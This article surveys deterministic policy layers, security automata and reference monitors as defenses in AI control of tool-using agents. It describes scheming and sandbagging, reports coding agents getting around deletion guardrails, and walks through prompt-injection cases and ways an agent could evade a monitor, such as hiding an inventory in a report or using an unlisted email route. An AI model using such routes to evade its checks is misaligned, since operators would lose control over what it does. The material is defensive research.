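# Deterministic policy layers as trusted components in AI control for agents

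## What a policy layer is, and in what sense it is trusted

A deterministic policy layer is ordinary, non-learned code that stands between an AI agent and its tools and uses fixed rules to allow or deny each action before it takes effect. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers worked out the theory in the early 1970s for computers shared by many people. Builders of AI agents have since adopted it widely. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that plan industrial equipment maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the model "the dominant defense pattern". AI control is the practice of using a model safely while assuming that it may be working against its operators. A deterministic policy layer is also attractive for this purpose because it has no aims of its own.

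### From proposal to effect

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. The model itself only produces text. To open a file, it writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, parses the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A long task can repeat this cycle hundreds of times with nobody reviewing it. An action is any tool call, command or message that the agent proposes and that would have an effect outside the model. It is only text until other software carries it out, so a check can run first.

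Designs use the gap differently. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checks each tool call with small Python functions that take the call's arguments and the current state of a database and return a verdict. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) intercepts each call, computes which permissions it requires (writing to the calendar for October 15, say), and lets it through only if the user has granted all of them. Shell commands are harder to check because their text may not reveal their effects; one line can start a script that touches dozens of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command first in a throwaway copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. Its engine records what the command did, applies the rules to that record, then commits or discards the changes. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) extends the gap further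 by requiring a decision only before an effect becomes irreversible, so the agent can keep working against a staged copy while the monitor evaluates a doubtful file write.

A maintenance agent on a company's server might be allowed to read and write files, run commands, edit the company's billing program and upload status reports to an outside site. The server also holds a confidential inventory file. Sistla and colleagues open their paper with the core of this case: the owner wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks and send harmless reports to the outside site, but never to send the inventory there. Taking away a tool would not solve the problem, because reading the file and uploading reports are both legitimate. The harm comes from combining them to upload the inventory. Write access to the billing program creates a different danger, because a file-permission check allows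 bad edits as well as good ones.

### What AI control assumes

AI control assumes that developers may be unable to tell whether a capable model shares their aims, and tries to limit the damage if it does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes treating the model much like an "untrusted insider", with access control, logging and audits. An AI system will probably have narrower tasks than a human employee, so its operators can limit its permissions more closely to what those tasks require.

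Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues aims its operators do not share and hides this from them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for it outside the laboratory in *Scheming in the wild*. They examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, a label that also covers open disobedience with no concealment. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. People tend to post what alarms them, so the count shows that such behavior happens in ordinary use but gives little idea of how often. None of the incidents was catastrophic. Some are directly relevant to policy layers, however, because coding agents got around guardrails meant to stop them from deleting files, and users lost important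 files.

An agent can also do harm without any hidden aim. It may misread the task, or it may follow a prompt injection (instructions an outsider has planted in text the agent reads, such as a web page or a log file). A policy layer works the same way in all these cases because its rules depend on the action, not on what led the agent to propose it. Sharma and Grossman therefore treat the agent as untrusted regardless of its origin or intent. In their example, a user wants room in the calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting appointments.

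### Monitors, prompts and sandboxes

A policy layer is easy to confuse with other safeguards, such as a learned monitor, which is a trained model that reads an agent's actions and judges whether they are harmful. Many commercial harnesses already include one, usually a second language model that reviews commands before they run. Unlike fixed rules, a learned monitor can weigh intent, so it might well flag a change to the billing program that quietly rounds every invoice up. But its judgments are probabilistic, as Sistla and colleagues point out, and injected text can mislead it as well as the agent.

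An operator can also write into the agent's prompt that the inventory must stay on the machine. *Against Coercion* (2026), an essay critical of the whole control approach, contrasts this kind of instruction with an elevator, which stays within safe limits because its builders made it unable to leave them, not because it follows safety instructions. Safety text in a prompt works only if the model interprets it and carries it out, which in the control setting means relying on a model that is not trusted to enforce the rule. The essay doubts that the elevator's kind of safety carries over to AI systems at all. But a policy layer comes fairly close to it, because the rule is applied to the action, outside the model, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. Hempel and colleagues similarly write that defenses in the prompt or the model make an agent less likely to follow injected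 instructions, but give no structural guarantee that it won't.

The mechanism most similar to a policy layer is the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can affect. A sandbox around the maintenance agent could block every network address except the reporting site and every directory except those the job needs. The agent could still read the inventory and upload files to the site, so the sandbox would not stop it from uploading the inventory there. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that stays within its authority while serving someone else's ends. Hempel and colleagues note that several real attacks on agents worked this way, exploiting no software flaw and using only permissions that the agents legitimately had. A scheming agent could do the same for its own ends.

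They therefore separate *confinement*, which ensures that effects leave the environment only through the monitor, from *authorization*, the decision about which effects to release. Authorization depends on confinement, because if effects can reach the world by an unmonitored route, the rules bind only an agent that happens not to use it. In practice the boundary between sandbox and policy layer blurs a little, since a sandbox's list of reachable addresses is a coarse fixed rule.

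### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, calling a component "trusted" is closer to a warning than to praise. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. His example is an NSA employee seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet, who is "trusted but not trustworthy". Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traces the same usage through the early literature, where trusted components are "those that can hurt you" and trustworthy ones come with evidence that they will not.

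The trusted base of a system consists of all the parts whose failure could break the policy, whether or not they deserve trust. Gollmann remarks that such bases "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". Every addition to the base therefore adds risk, and the base is usually larger than the policy code. In Sharma and Grossman's system, for example, it includes the calendar application, which must correctly declare that deleting an entry requires write permission.

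So calling a policy layer a trusted component describes its position, not whether it deserves that position. The other usual candidate is a weaker model. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists methods in which humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" monitor smarter, untrusted systems. The reason for trusting the weaker model is that it seems unable to scheme. As *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) observes, a model has to be capable of scheming before it can scheme, so a model that seems too weak to plan and conceal a betrayal may be safe enough whatever its aims. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on tests of what the model can do, and a model that could scheme might deliberately underperform on those tests. Developers also have to reassess this with each stronger generation. The *Singapore Consensus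 2026* counts the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap.

The case for trusting fixed code does not depend on a guess about capability, because such code has no aims to conceal. People can read it, and it gives the same verdict on the same action in the same state every time, so a test result for that case holds on later runs. For small programs, people can also prove properties of the code. Sistla and colleagues write their rules in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, and prove, among other things, that adding rules cannot bypass a required one and that a denied action leaves the recorded security state unchanged. Users can also state their own invariants, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, and prove that the policy satisfies them.

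None of this makes code inherently trustworthy. Programs have bugs, a capable agent may find them, and a proof covers only the property that someone stated. Sharma and Grossman warn that their framework will not supply a necessary restriction if the person writing the permissions leaves it out. The framework keeps actions within the permissions but cannot ensure that the agent does the right thing with them. The difference is that operators checking the component itself are looking for mistakes, which are hard to find but do not change in response to the search.

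### The reference monitor

The standard requirements for such a check come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James P. Anderson's 1972 report for a US Air Force panel on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Earlier defenses had mostly aimed to keep outsiders out, but the panel was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate access to the machine and could write and run programs on it. A scheming agent with a command line is in almost the same position, and both Sistla and colleagues and Hempel and colleagues take their framework from the study.

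Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested. To show what goes wrong when these requirements aren't met, Anderson examined GCOS III, an operating system of the time, on a Honeywell 635 computer and found that it met none of them.

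The hardware provided a partial check, a register that kept each program inside its own stretch of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state with that check off, even when working on a user's behalf. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too has to be tamper-proof and small. The maintenance agent's operators would also leave actions unchecked if their layer examined calls to the upload tool but not the scripts that the agent writes and runs. Complete mediation, the condition that every relevant action passes the check before it takes effect, is therefore what Hempel and colleagues call an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism.

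If GCOS III as a whole is counted as the monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Anderson explains in the study's second volume that "small enough" amounts to provable correctness. Testing is no substitute, according to the first volume, because the "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems could reveal flaws but couldn't show that a system was secure. A failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown, and no known team had yet failed. A policy layer can also become too complex to verify, even with little code, if its rules accumulate so many exceptions that nobody can work out what they jointly allow.

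On tampering, Anderson noted only that attackers had penetrated GCOS III in a number of exercises. The maintenance agent's operators would be no better protected if they kept the layer's rules in a directory the agent can write to.

Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes the system identifies its users correctly, physical security and communications hold up, and the hardware works. It also doesn't protect against a trap door that a programmer has hidden in the underlying software, so the study recommended that people with security clearances write the security functions in a secure environment. A similar risk arises with AI. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that AI developers use their own internal models to automate safety evaluation and oversight, so a policy layer could be written by the same kind of system it is meant to restrain. The monitor also enforces whatever its table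 contains. In Anderson's scheme the entries come from "an external authority", so someone at the company has to decide what the maintenance agent's entries should be and write them as rules.

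## Rules that judge one action at a time

The simplest rule an operator can write is a function that takes a proposed action (a tool name and the arguments the agent has filled in) and returns allow or deny. It keeps no record of earlier actions. Some rules, like the Python checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, also read the current state of a database.

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for a toolkit that governs agents, bars language models from the allow-or-deny step so that verdicts stay reproducible and easy to audit. Microsoft accepts that nuanced reasoning about free text must then happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the rules. Writing the rules in a formal language does not by itself guarantee reproducible verdicts. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues present FORGE, a monitor whose rules use Datalog,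 a logic language originally developed for database queries. FORGE also lets a rule call a language model as one of its conditions, and they acknowledge that such a rule is only probabilistic.

### Lists, limits and lookups

An allowlist names the tools, files or network addresses that an agent may use. Palumbo and colleagues tested a tool allowlist on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the text returned by tools is meant to divert an assistant from the user's request. A language model first chose the tools that the request seemed to need, and the agent could use only those. The allowlist reduced the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 25.2% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.0% to 72.4%. An allowlist can leave out a tool that the work requires, and it can't stop an attack that needs only the listed tools.

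Finer-grained rules limit the arguments of a call. τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, has a policy that caps bookings at five passengers, and a rule can enforce the cap by comparing the passenger count with five. Missing arguments need a separate rule. A rule that denies unapproved destinations has nothing to compare when the destination field is empty, so Palumbo and colleagues added another rule to their AgentDojo policy that denies calls with no destination.

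Judging an action often requires information that isn't in its arguments. A request to cancel a flight may contain little more than a reservation number, so the cancellation check in *Reason Less, Verify More* looks up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. What the customer says doesn't affect the verdict. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the check handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without it in at most one.

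*ConfGuard* checks decisions against a physical model instead of a database. In its main tests, on data from simulated jet engines, a trained predictor estimates from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left, with a margin of about 28 cycles either way. A fixed policy turns that range into a decision:

- maintain now, if even the top of the range is below 25 cycles;
- take no action, if even the bottom is above 60;
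- inspect, in every other case.

The layer rejects any work order whose urgency differs from the policy's decision. Suppose the estimate is 70 cycles, with a range of roughly 42 to 98, and a planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance. The agent may still report the 70 cycles truthfully, so a rule that only compared the reported number with the range would accept the order. The layer rejects it because the policy calls for an inspection instead.

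In tests with the open model Qwen3-14B, injected text produced the urgency the attacker wanted in 29% of cases when the only defense was in the prompt, and in none when the check was used. *ConfGuard* notes that this result is less impressive than it looks, because the check tests the same property that defines a successful attack. The check did not block injections that changed the part number, the technician's certification or the scheduled time.

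The check also assumes that the sensor readings are true, so the layer enforces the wrong decision if an attacker falsifies them. *ConfGuard* therefore adds an earlier check, which relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life cannot rise and cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. If a new estimate departs too far from this pattern, given the engine's recent history, the case goes to a human. This cut a covert attacker's reach on healthy engines from 52.9% to 4.6%, although a persistent attacker kept most of its reach in another configuration. Palumbo and colleagues call the underlying condition faithful observation, meaning that the facts given to the check must accurately describe the action and its history.

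### Combining verdicts

Two rules in a policy may conflict over the same action. Palumbo et al. and Sistla et al. resolve this in the same way. If any rule denies the action, the layer blocks it. If at least one rule allows it and none denies it, the action goes ahead. If no rule matches, a default applies. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and adding a permission can't accidentally cancel a prohibition.

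The default matters most when the agent's tools change. Suppose the company gives its maintenance agent a new tool for restoring backups, and nobody updates the policy. If the default is to allow, the agent can immediately overwrite current files with old ones, and no error message reveals the gap. If the default is to deny, every call to the tool fails until someone writes a rule for it, which is inconvenient but alerts people to the gap.

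Allowing by default is still common, because it spares the author from listing every harmless action in advance. Sistla and colleagues do so in the policy they use for their experiments. An author can limit the risk by writing prohibitions with exceptions. For example, FORGE's rules for the shop deny calls to all but a short list of tools until the customer has logged in, so the prohibition automatically covers any new tool.

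Operators also need to choose a default for when a check crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the harness records the error and lets the call proceed, so that a bug in a rule does not block legitimate work. That is reasonable for an experiment on customer service, but a poor choice for an agent that may be working against its operators, since a call that triggers the bug would go through unchecked.

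### Three rules for the maintenance agent

Suppose the maintenance agent's policy denies by default and has three rules:

- **Working files:** allow reading and writing in the working directory, which holds the inventory, the status reports and the billing program.
- **Reporting site:** allow uploads to the reporting site.
- **Inventory:** deny any upload of the inventory file.

| Proposed action | Rules that match | Verdict |
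|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory | Working files (allow) | Allow |
| Upload the status report to the reporting site | Reporting site (allow) | Allow |
| Upload the inventory to the reporting site | Reporting site (allow), Inventory (deny) | Deny, because a denial overrides |
| Upload the status report to another site | None | Deny, by default |

All four verdicts are what the owner wants. But the agent may read the inventory and edit the status report, so it can copy the inventory into the report. If it then uploads the report to the reporting site, the layer allows the upload and the inventory leaves the company.

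Sistla and colleagues use almost the same sequence to show the flaw in such rules. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory into it and uploads it again. Both uploads have the same tool, file name and destination. A deterministic rule that sees only these must allow both uploads or deny both, and adding more such rules cannot change that. A rule could inspect the file's contents at the moment of upload, but it would have to recognize the inventory in any form the agent might give it. Otherwise, the layer needs a record of what the agent has done or where the data has gone. Even a simple quota, such as ten uploads a day, requires a record of past uploads.

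### Commands that cannot be read in advance

The three rules also depend on the form of the calls. A structured tool call has labeled parts, so the layer can read the file and the destination directly. The text of a shell command shows less reliably what the command will do, because the shell fills in variables and wildcards at run time and uses other programs for most of the work, and their behavior depends on the state of the machine.

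*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, illustrates this with a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a video game service. The script worked out the path of its own folder and, more than 300 lines later, deleted everything under that path. When a user started the script from inside the folder, the path was empty, and the same line deleted every file on the machine that the user could change.

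Tools that analyze scripts have improved greatly. Lazarek and colleagues' SaSh, which simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values, found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts, while the standard checker found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. However, it looks for scripts that go wrong under ordinary conditions, and a policy layer for an untrusted agent must also account for malicious inputs. SaSh's designers deliberately excluded those because almost any deletion could be harmful in some hostile situation, and warning about them all would flag most scripts.

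A different approach is to run the command in isolation first and judge what it did. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called try that does this. The command reads the real files, but anything it writes or deletes goes into a temporary layer on top of them, so the whole disk doesn't have to be copied. The command sees the files and the layer combined. When it finishes, the layer holds a list of changes, and the user can apply all, some or none of them. In one example, a language model writes a clean-up script with the same fault as the Steam updater. The list shows that the script deleted the system's main directories in the temporary layer, and the user discards the changes, leaving the real files intact.

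Try protects against accidents, and Lamprou and colleagues explicitly exclude programs that deliberately work around it from its scope. Sistla and colleagues extend its design to untrusted agents. They add a trace of each program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. Their engine translates the trace into a short list of actions like "read", "copy" and "upload". Nobody can take back data once it has left the machine, so the engine checks everything the command has done so far before a proxy releases any network request.

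This would let the inventory rule work on scripts. If a program reads the inventory and then contacts the reporting site, the engine records an upload of the inventory, even if the command line doesn't mention that file. But running the command in a copy still doesn't give the engine a memory of earlier commands. If the agent copies the inventory into the report in one command and uploads the report in the next, the second run shows only an upload of the report.

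The trace shows which files a program opened but not how the program used their contents, so the engine treats whatever a program writes as possibly containing anything it has read. A harmless search through every file on the machine therefore counts as reading the secret ones, and the layer may then block the agent's later work. The trusted base also grows to include the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file layer, the proxy and the code that translates the trace.

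### Why blocking an action can raise task success

The tool allowlist left more tasks unfinished, but in τ²-Bench's airline tests, a layer that blocks actions left fewer unfinished. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool returns a success message, and the agent may tell the customer that all is well. The task has already failed, though, because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A denial leaves the database unchanged and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try something else.

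*Reason Less, Verify More*, a paper for a workshop in August 2026, measured how often this matters. It ran gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, on all 50 airline tasks five times each. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error message. It then added four checks, covering cancellations, baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records that the agent had not yet read. The last check requires some memory of the session. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose more, from 8% to 26%.

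Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other 24 tasks could be chance. The study compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 of 42 times. A fixed rule that misstates the policy makes the same mistake every time. The researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

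If this explanation is right, added checks should help little where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. A small comparison on eight of the shop tasks is consistent with that. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks added, but the drop is within the range of chance, and most of it came from a bug in one of the checks.

Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test with three models that were at the frontier at the time. They used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with four trials per task for each model. They translated the benchmark's written policies into several dozen rules for each domain. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), compiling company policies into guard code. The agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. Many of the rules also depend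 on the conversation or earlier calls, such as whether the customer has confirmed a booking, so the results don't measure single-action rules alone.

| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
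| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The pattern of denials explains much of the difference between models. In the airline tests, FORGE blocked at least one action on 19 tasks for GPT-5.2, 12 for Claude and only 2 for Gemini. Gemini improved on those two tasks, and its overall loss came from the 48 where FORGE blocked nothing, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. Variation of that size makes the average retail gain of 1.1 points weak evidence on its own. The clearest result is that average success across the three models rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on airline tasks with a denial and stayed at 84.8% on the rest.

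GPT-5.2 is the only model both studies tested. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the paper's four checks. The paper did not repeat that run, and the lower end of the gain's confidence interval is close to zero. But Palumbo and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain from a similar starting point, using different rules and a different simulated customer, which makes a real effect more likely. The effect should shrink as models attempt fewer forbidden actions.

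Task success also depends on what the agent does after a denial. Agents completed 52 of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE blocked something, but in one task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the same check kept blocking the agent, and it failed all five times. These agents were trying to serve the customer, so an explanation of the denial helped them find a permitted way to do it. A scheming agent that wanted the forbidden result would not use the explanation that way, so we can infer little about such an agent from the gains in task success.

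The scores may understate how much the rules improve compliance for ordinary agents, because τ²-Bench does not penalize every policy breach. Palumbo and colleagues audited the retail trials run without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the shop's policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still received full marks.

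## Permission state machines: rules that depend on what came before

The policy layer needs a record of earlier actions to stop the maintenance agent from uploading the inventory inside its status report. A permission state machine keeps this record and uses it to determine which actions the agent may take next.

### The security automaton

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gave these rules their standard form, the security automaton. It consists of:

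- a set of states, each of which sums up what matters about the past;
- one or more initial states;
- a set of input symbols, which represent the steps that the monitored program can take;
- a transition function, which takes a state and an input symbol and returns the set of states that may come next.

The monitor keeps a set of current states, beginning with the initial ones. When the program is about to take a step, the monitor applies the transition function to that step and each current state, and the results become the new set of current states. If no current state has a transition for that step, the new set is empty and the monitor rejects the run.

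Schneider's first example is the policy "no Send after FileRead", which needs only two states. The machine starts in the state "no file read" and stays there until the program reads a file, which moves it to the state "file read". It then stays in that state for every step except a send, which is forbidden because the state has no transition for it.

For the maintenance agent, "file read" here means reading the inventory, and "send" means any upload. A run might go as follows.

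| Step | Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a log file | Inventory unread | Allow | Inventory unread |
| 2 | Upload the status report | Inventory unread | Allow | Inventory unread |
| 3 | Read the inventory | Inventory unread | Allow | Inventory read |
| 4 | Copy the inventory into the report | Inventory read | Allow | Inventory read |
| 5 | Upload the status report | Inventory read | Deny | Inventory read |

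One bit of memory is enough for the automaton to tell the two uploads, steps 2 and 5, apart.

Schneider's monitor terminates a program that attempts a violation. A policy layer for agents usually returns a denial, leaves the state unchanged and lets the agent try something else. According to Schneider, letting monitors respond this way would not change which policies they can enforce.

The automaton enforces the owner's rule only if its symbols match what happens on the machine. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that somebody has to identify them all. If the maintenance agent can also send email and nobody has counted email as a send, the agent can use it as an alternative to step 5. The agent must also be unable to write to the variables that hold the state, or it could set "read" back to "unread". *Formal Runtime Verification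 for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tried history-based rules on existing security benchmarks, treats trustworthy records of where data came from as a prerequisite for such rules. The policy layer must therefore accurately observe every earlier action that the rule depends on, as well as the current one.

### What such a monitor can enforce

Schneider also worked out which policies a monitor of this kind could enforce at all, given that it sees only the steps so far and can only let the program continue or stop it. He defined a policy very broadly, as any condition on the set of runs that a program can produce. An enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

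- It judges each run alone. There is a test for single runs, and the program satisfies the policy if and only if every one of its runs passes.
- It never has to excuse a bad beginning because of a good ending. If a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at any moment, and the bad beginning would then be the whole run.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If a run fails the test, some finite beginning of it already fails.

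Policies that meet all three are safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite part of a single run. Monitors of this kind therefore enforce only safety properties. "No upload after reading the inventory" is a safety property because the forbidden upload completes the violation. "The agent eventually deletes its temporary files" is not, because at any point in a run the agent could still delete them later. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

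A ban on information flow fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have output in other runs. A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out the flow, such as the ban on uploads after a read. Schneider notes that the stricter policy may also forbid harmless runs. At the extreme, a policy that forbids every run satisfies any safety requirement.

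It follows from the theorem that if two monitors check the same program and each step needs approval from both, the runs they allow satisfy both policies. The owner could therefore write one small automaton for the inventory and another for backups, check each separately, and run them together.

### Suppressing, inserting and merely observing

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker studied monitors that can suppress an action without ending the run, or insert actions that the program never proposed. An edit automaton can do both. In their example, a customer at a market must pay for any apples taken. If the customer takes apples before paying, the automaton withholds that action. If payment comes next, it releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts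 the transaction, so the unpaid taking never takes effect.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), later proved that this technique can enforce more than safety properties. One example is the rule that a run which does anything must eventually perform an audit. Schneider's monitor cannot enforce this rule, because a run that has not yet performed an audit may still do so. An edit automaton can, by holding back all the program's actions until the audit occurs, while signaling to the program that they have succeeded. If the audit never occurs, none of the actions takes effect. Sistla and colleagues use much the same idea when they run an agent's commands in a throwaway file system.

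A monitor can pretend that an action has happened only while the program needs nothing real from outside. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. Agents often choose their next step based on a live reply, which limits how long a policy layer can hold back their actions. Edit automata are also harder to combine. Bauer and colleagues observe that one may insert an action that another forbids, so running them in sequence does not always enforce both policies.

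Some events are beyond a monitor's control. Schneider noted that a rule that no one waits more than a set number of seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as a failure or a clock tick. A policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can stop.

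"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" compares two rules with time limits. The first forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by watching for the failure, counting time units and blocking logins until three have passed. The second requires a delivery within three units of every request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the violation occurs when time runs out, and the monitor can observe the clock but not stop it. By the same reasoning, the maintenance agent's policy layer could forbid edits to the billing program for an hour after a failed backup, but it could not guarantee a new backup within the hour.

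### State machines built for agents

An agent's state often has to include data as well as a record of which actions occurred. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a policy engine developed mostly at Google, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. An allowlist for this task must include the payment tool, so it permits payments of any amount to any account. Fixed limits on the arguments do not help, because the right recipient and amount are unknown until the agent reads the transaction history. A Sapien policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, stores the result, and allows a payment only if the recipient and amount appear among last week's transactions.

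Sapien expresses such policies as patterns of permitted calls and compiles them into an automaton whose states record progress through the task and the stored values. If the history so far matches several points in the pattern, the engine keeps all of them as current states, as in Schneider's definition, and denies any call that none of them permits.

Tiffany and colleagues evaluated the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. Tool allowlists ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents under Sapien came within a few percent of the success rate of unconstrained agents. This worst-case test suits AI control better than counting the attacks that succeed against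 one model, because a scheming agent would look for any harmful sequence the policy allows.

However, a language model writes Sapien's policy for each task, using the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model receives no text that an outsider could have planted, but Tiffany and colleagues assume that the model itself is uncompromised. It is therefore part of the trusted base, although it may be the same kind of system as the agent it restrains. Like FORGE, Sapien also lets a rule call a language model while the agent works.

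*LEANGUARD* (2026) focuses on making the rule checker correct. It attaches permits, requirements and prohibitions to tool calls, and these rules can refer to the history. Its developers proved in Lean that the running code gives the same verdict as the rules' formal definition for every possible history, and that errors lead to denial. Lean checks the proof when an operator builds the policy, so tool calls don't have to wait for it. The proof rules out a class of bugs in the checker, but the policy itself can still have gaps.

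*MENTOR* (2026) focuses more on what the agent does after a denial. If the agent makes a call too early, the reply names the call that has to come first. The rules can also list obligations that the agent must meet before finishing. This recovers part of what Schneider's theorem excludes. A layer can't ensure that the agent ever closes the repair ticket, but it can stop the agent from declaring the job done until it does.

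### Permissions that run out

A quota is a state machine whose state is a counter. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) examine what happens when operators revise such quotas in *Agenra*, a policy language with a core written in Lean. Agenra counts a call against a permission before the tool runs and does not reverse the count if the tool fails, because the outcome of a failed attempt may be unknown. If it did reverse the count, an agent whose email went out but returned an error could send another.

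Revisions to a policy can go wrong in surprising ways. Suppose an agent's task is to delete two objects, A and B, once each. Permission 1 covers one deletion of B, and permission 2 covers one deletion of A. The monitor counts each call against the first permission on the list that covers it and has not run out. Someone then loosens the policy by extending permission 1 to cover either object.

| Proposed deletions | Original policy | Permission 1 extended to A or B |
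|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | A allowed, B denied |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A again | Second deletion denied | Both allowed |

When the agent deletes A first, the monitor now uses up permission 1. Permission 2 does not cover B, so the agent cannot then delete B and finish a legitimate task. It can also delete A twice, once under each permission, which the original policy prevented. The second deletion would matter if, for example, a colleague had restored A in between. The obvious checks miss both problems, because each deletion is still permitted on its own and a test run that deletes B before A succeeds.

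A better way of assigning calls to permissions would not fully solve this. The monitor could look for any assignment that covers all the deletions, but it would still allow A twice unless the policy also limited deletions per object. It would also have to know what the agent will do next. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. If the agent deletes A, the monitor must count that deletion against one of the permissions, and either choice may block the next legitimate call. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to Barth and Mitchell's earlier work on licenses for digital media.

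Agenra instead checks a policy revision before it takes effect. The check looks for a way to match the counters of the old and new policies. Whenever the old policy's counters are high enough to allow a call, the new policy's counters must be too, and the match must still hold after the call. If the check finds such a match, the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, however long.

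Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions, made up of all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy and various additions, removals and changes of scope or quota. To find the right answers, a separate program explored the possible sequences and found that 21 revisions kept every sequence and 30 lost at least one. The check certified all 21 and none of the 30. It also certified a real change made by the developers of an open-source tool for building apps, which raised a message quota from five to ten. The researchers wrote the 51 revisions themselves, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how often real maintenance breaks a task.

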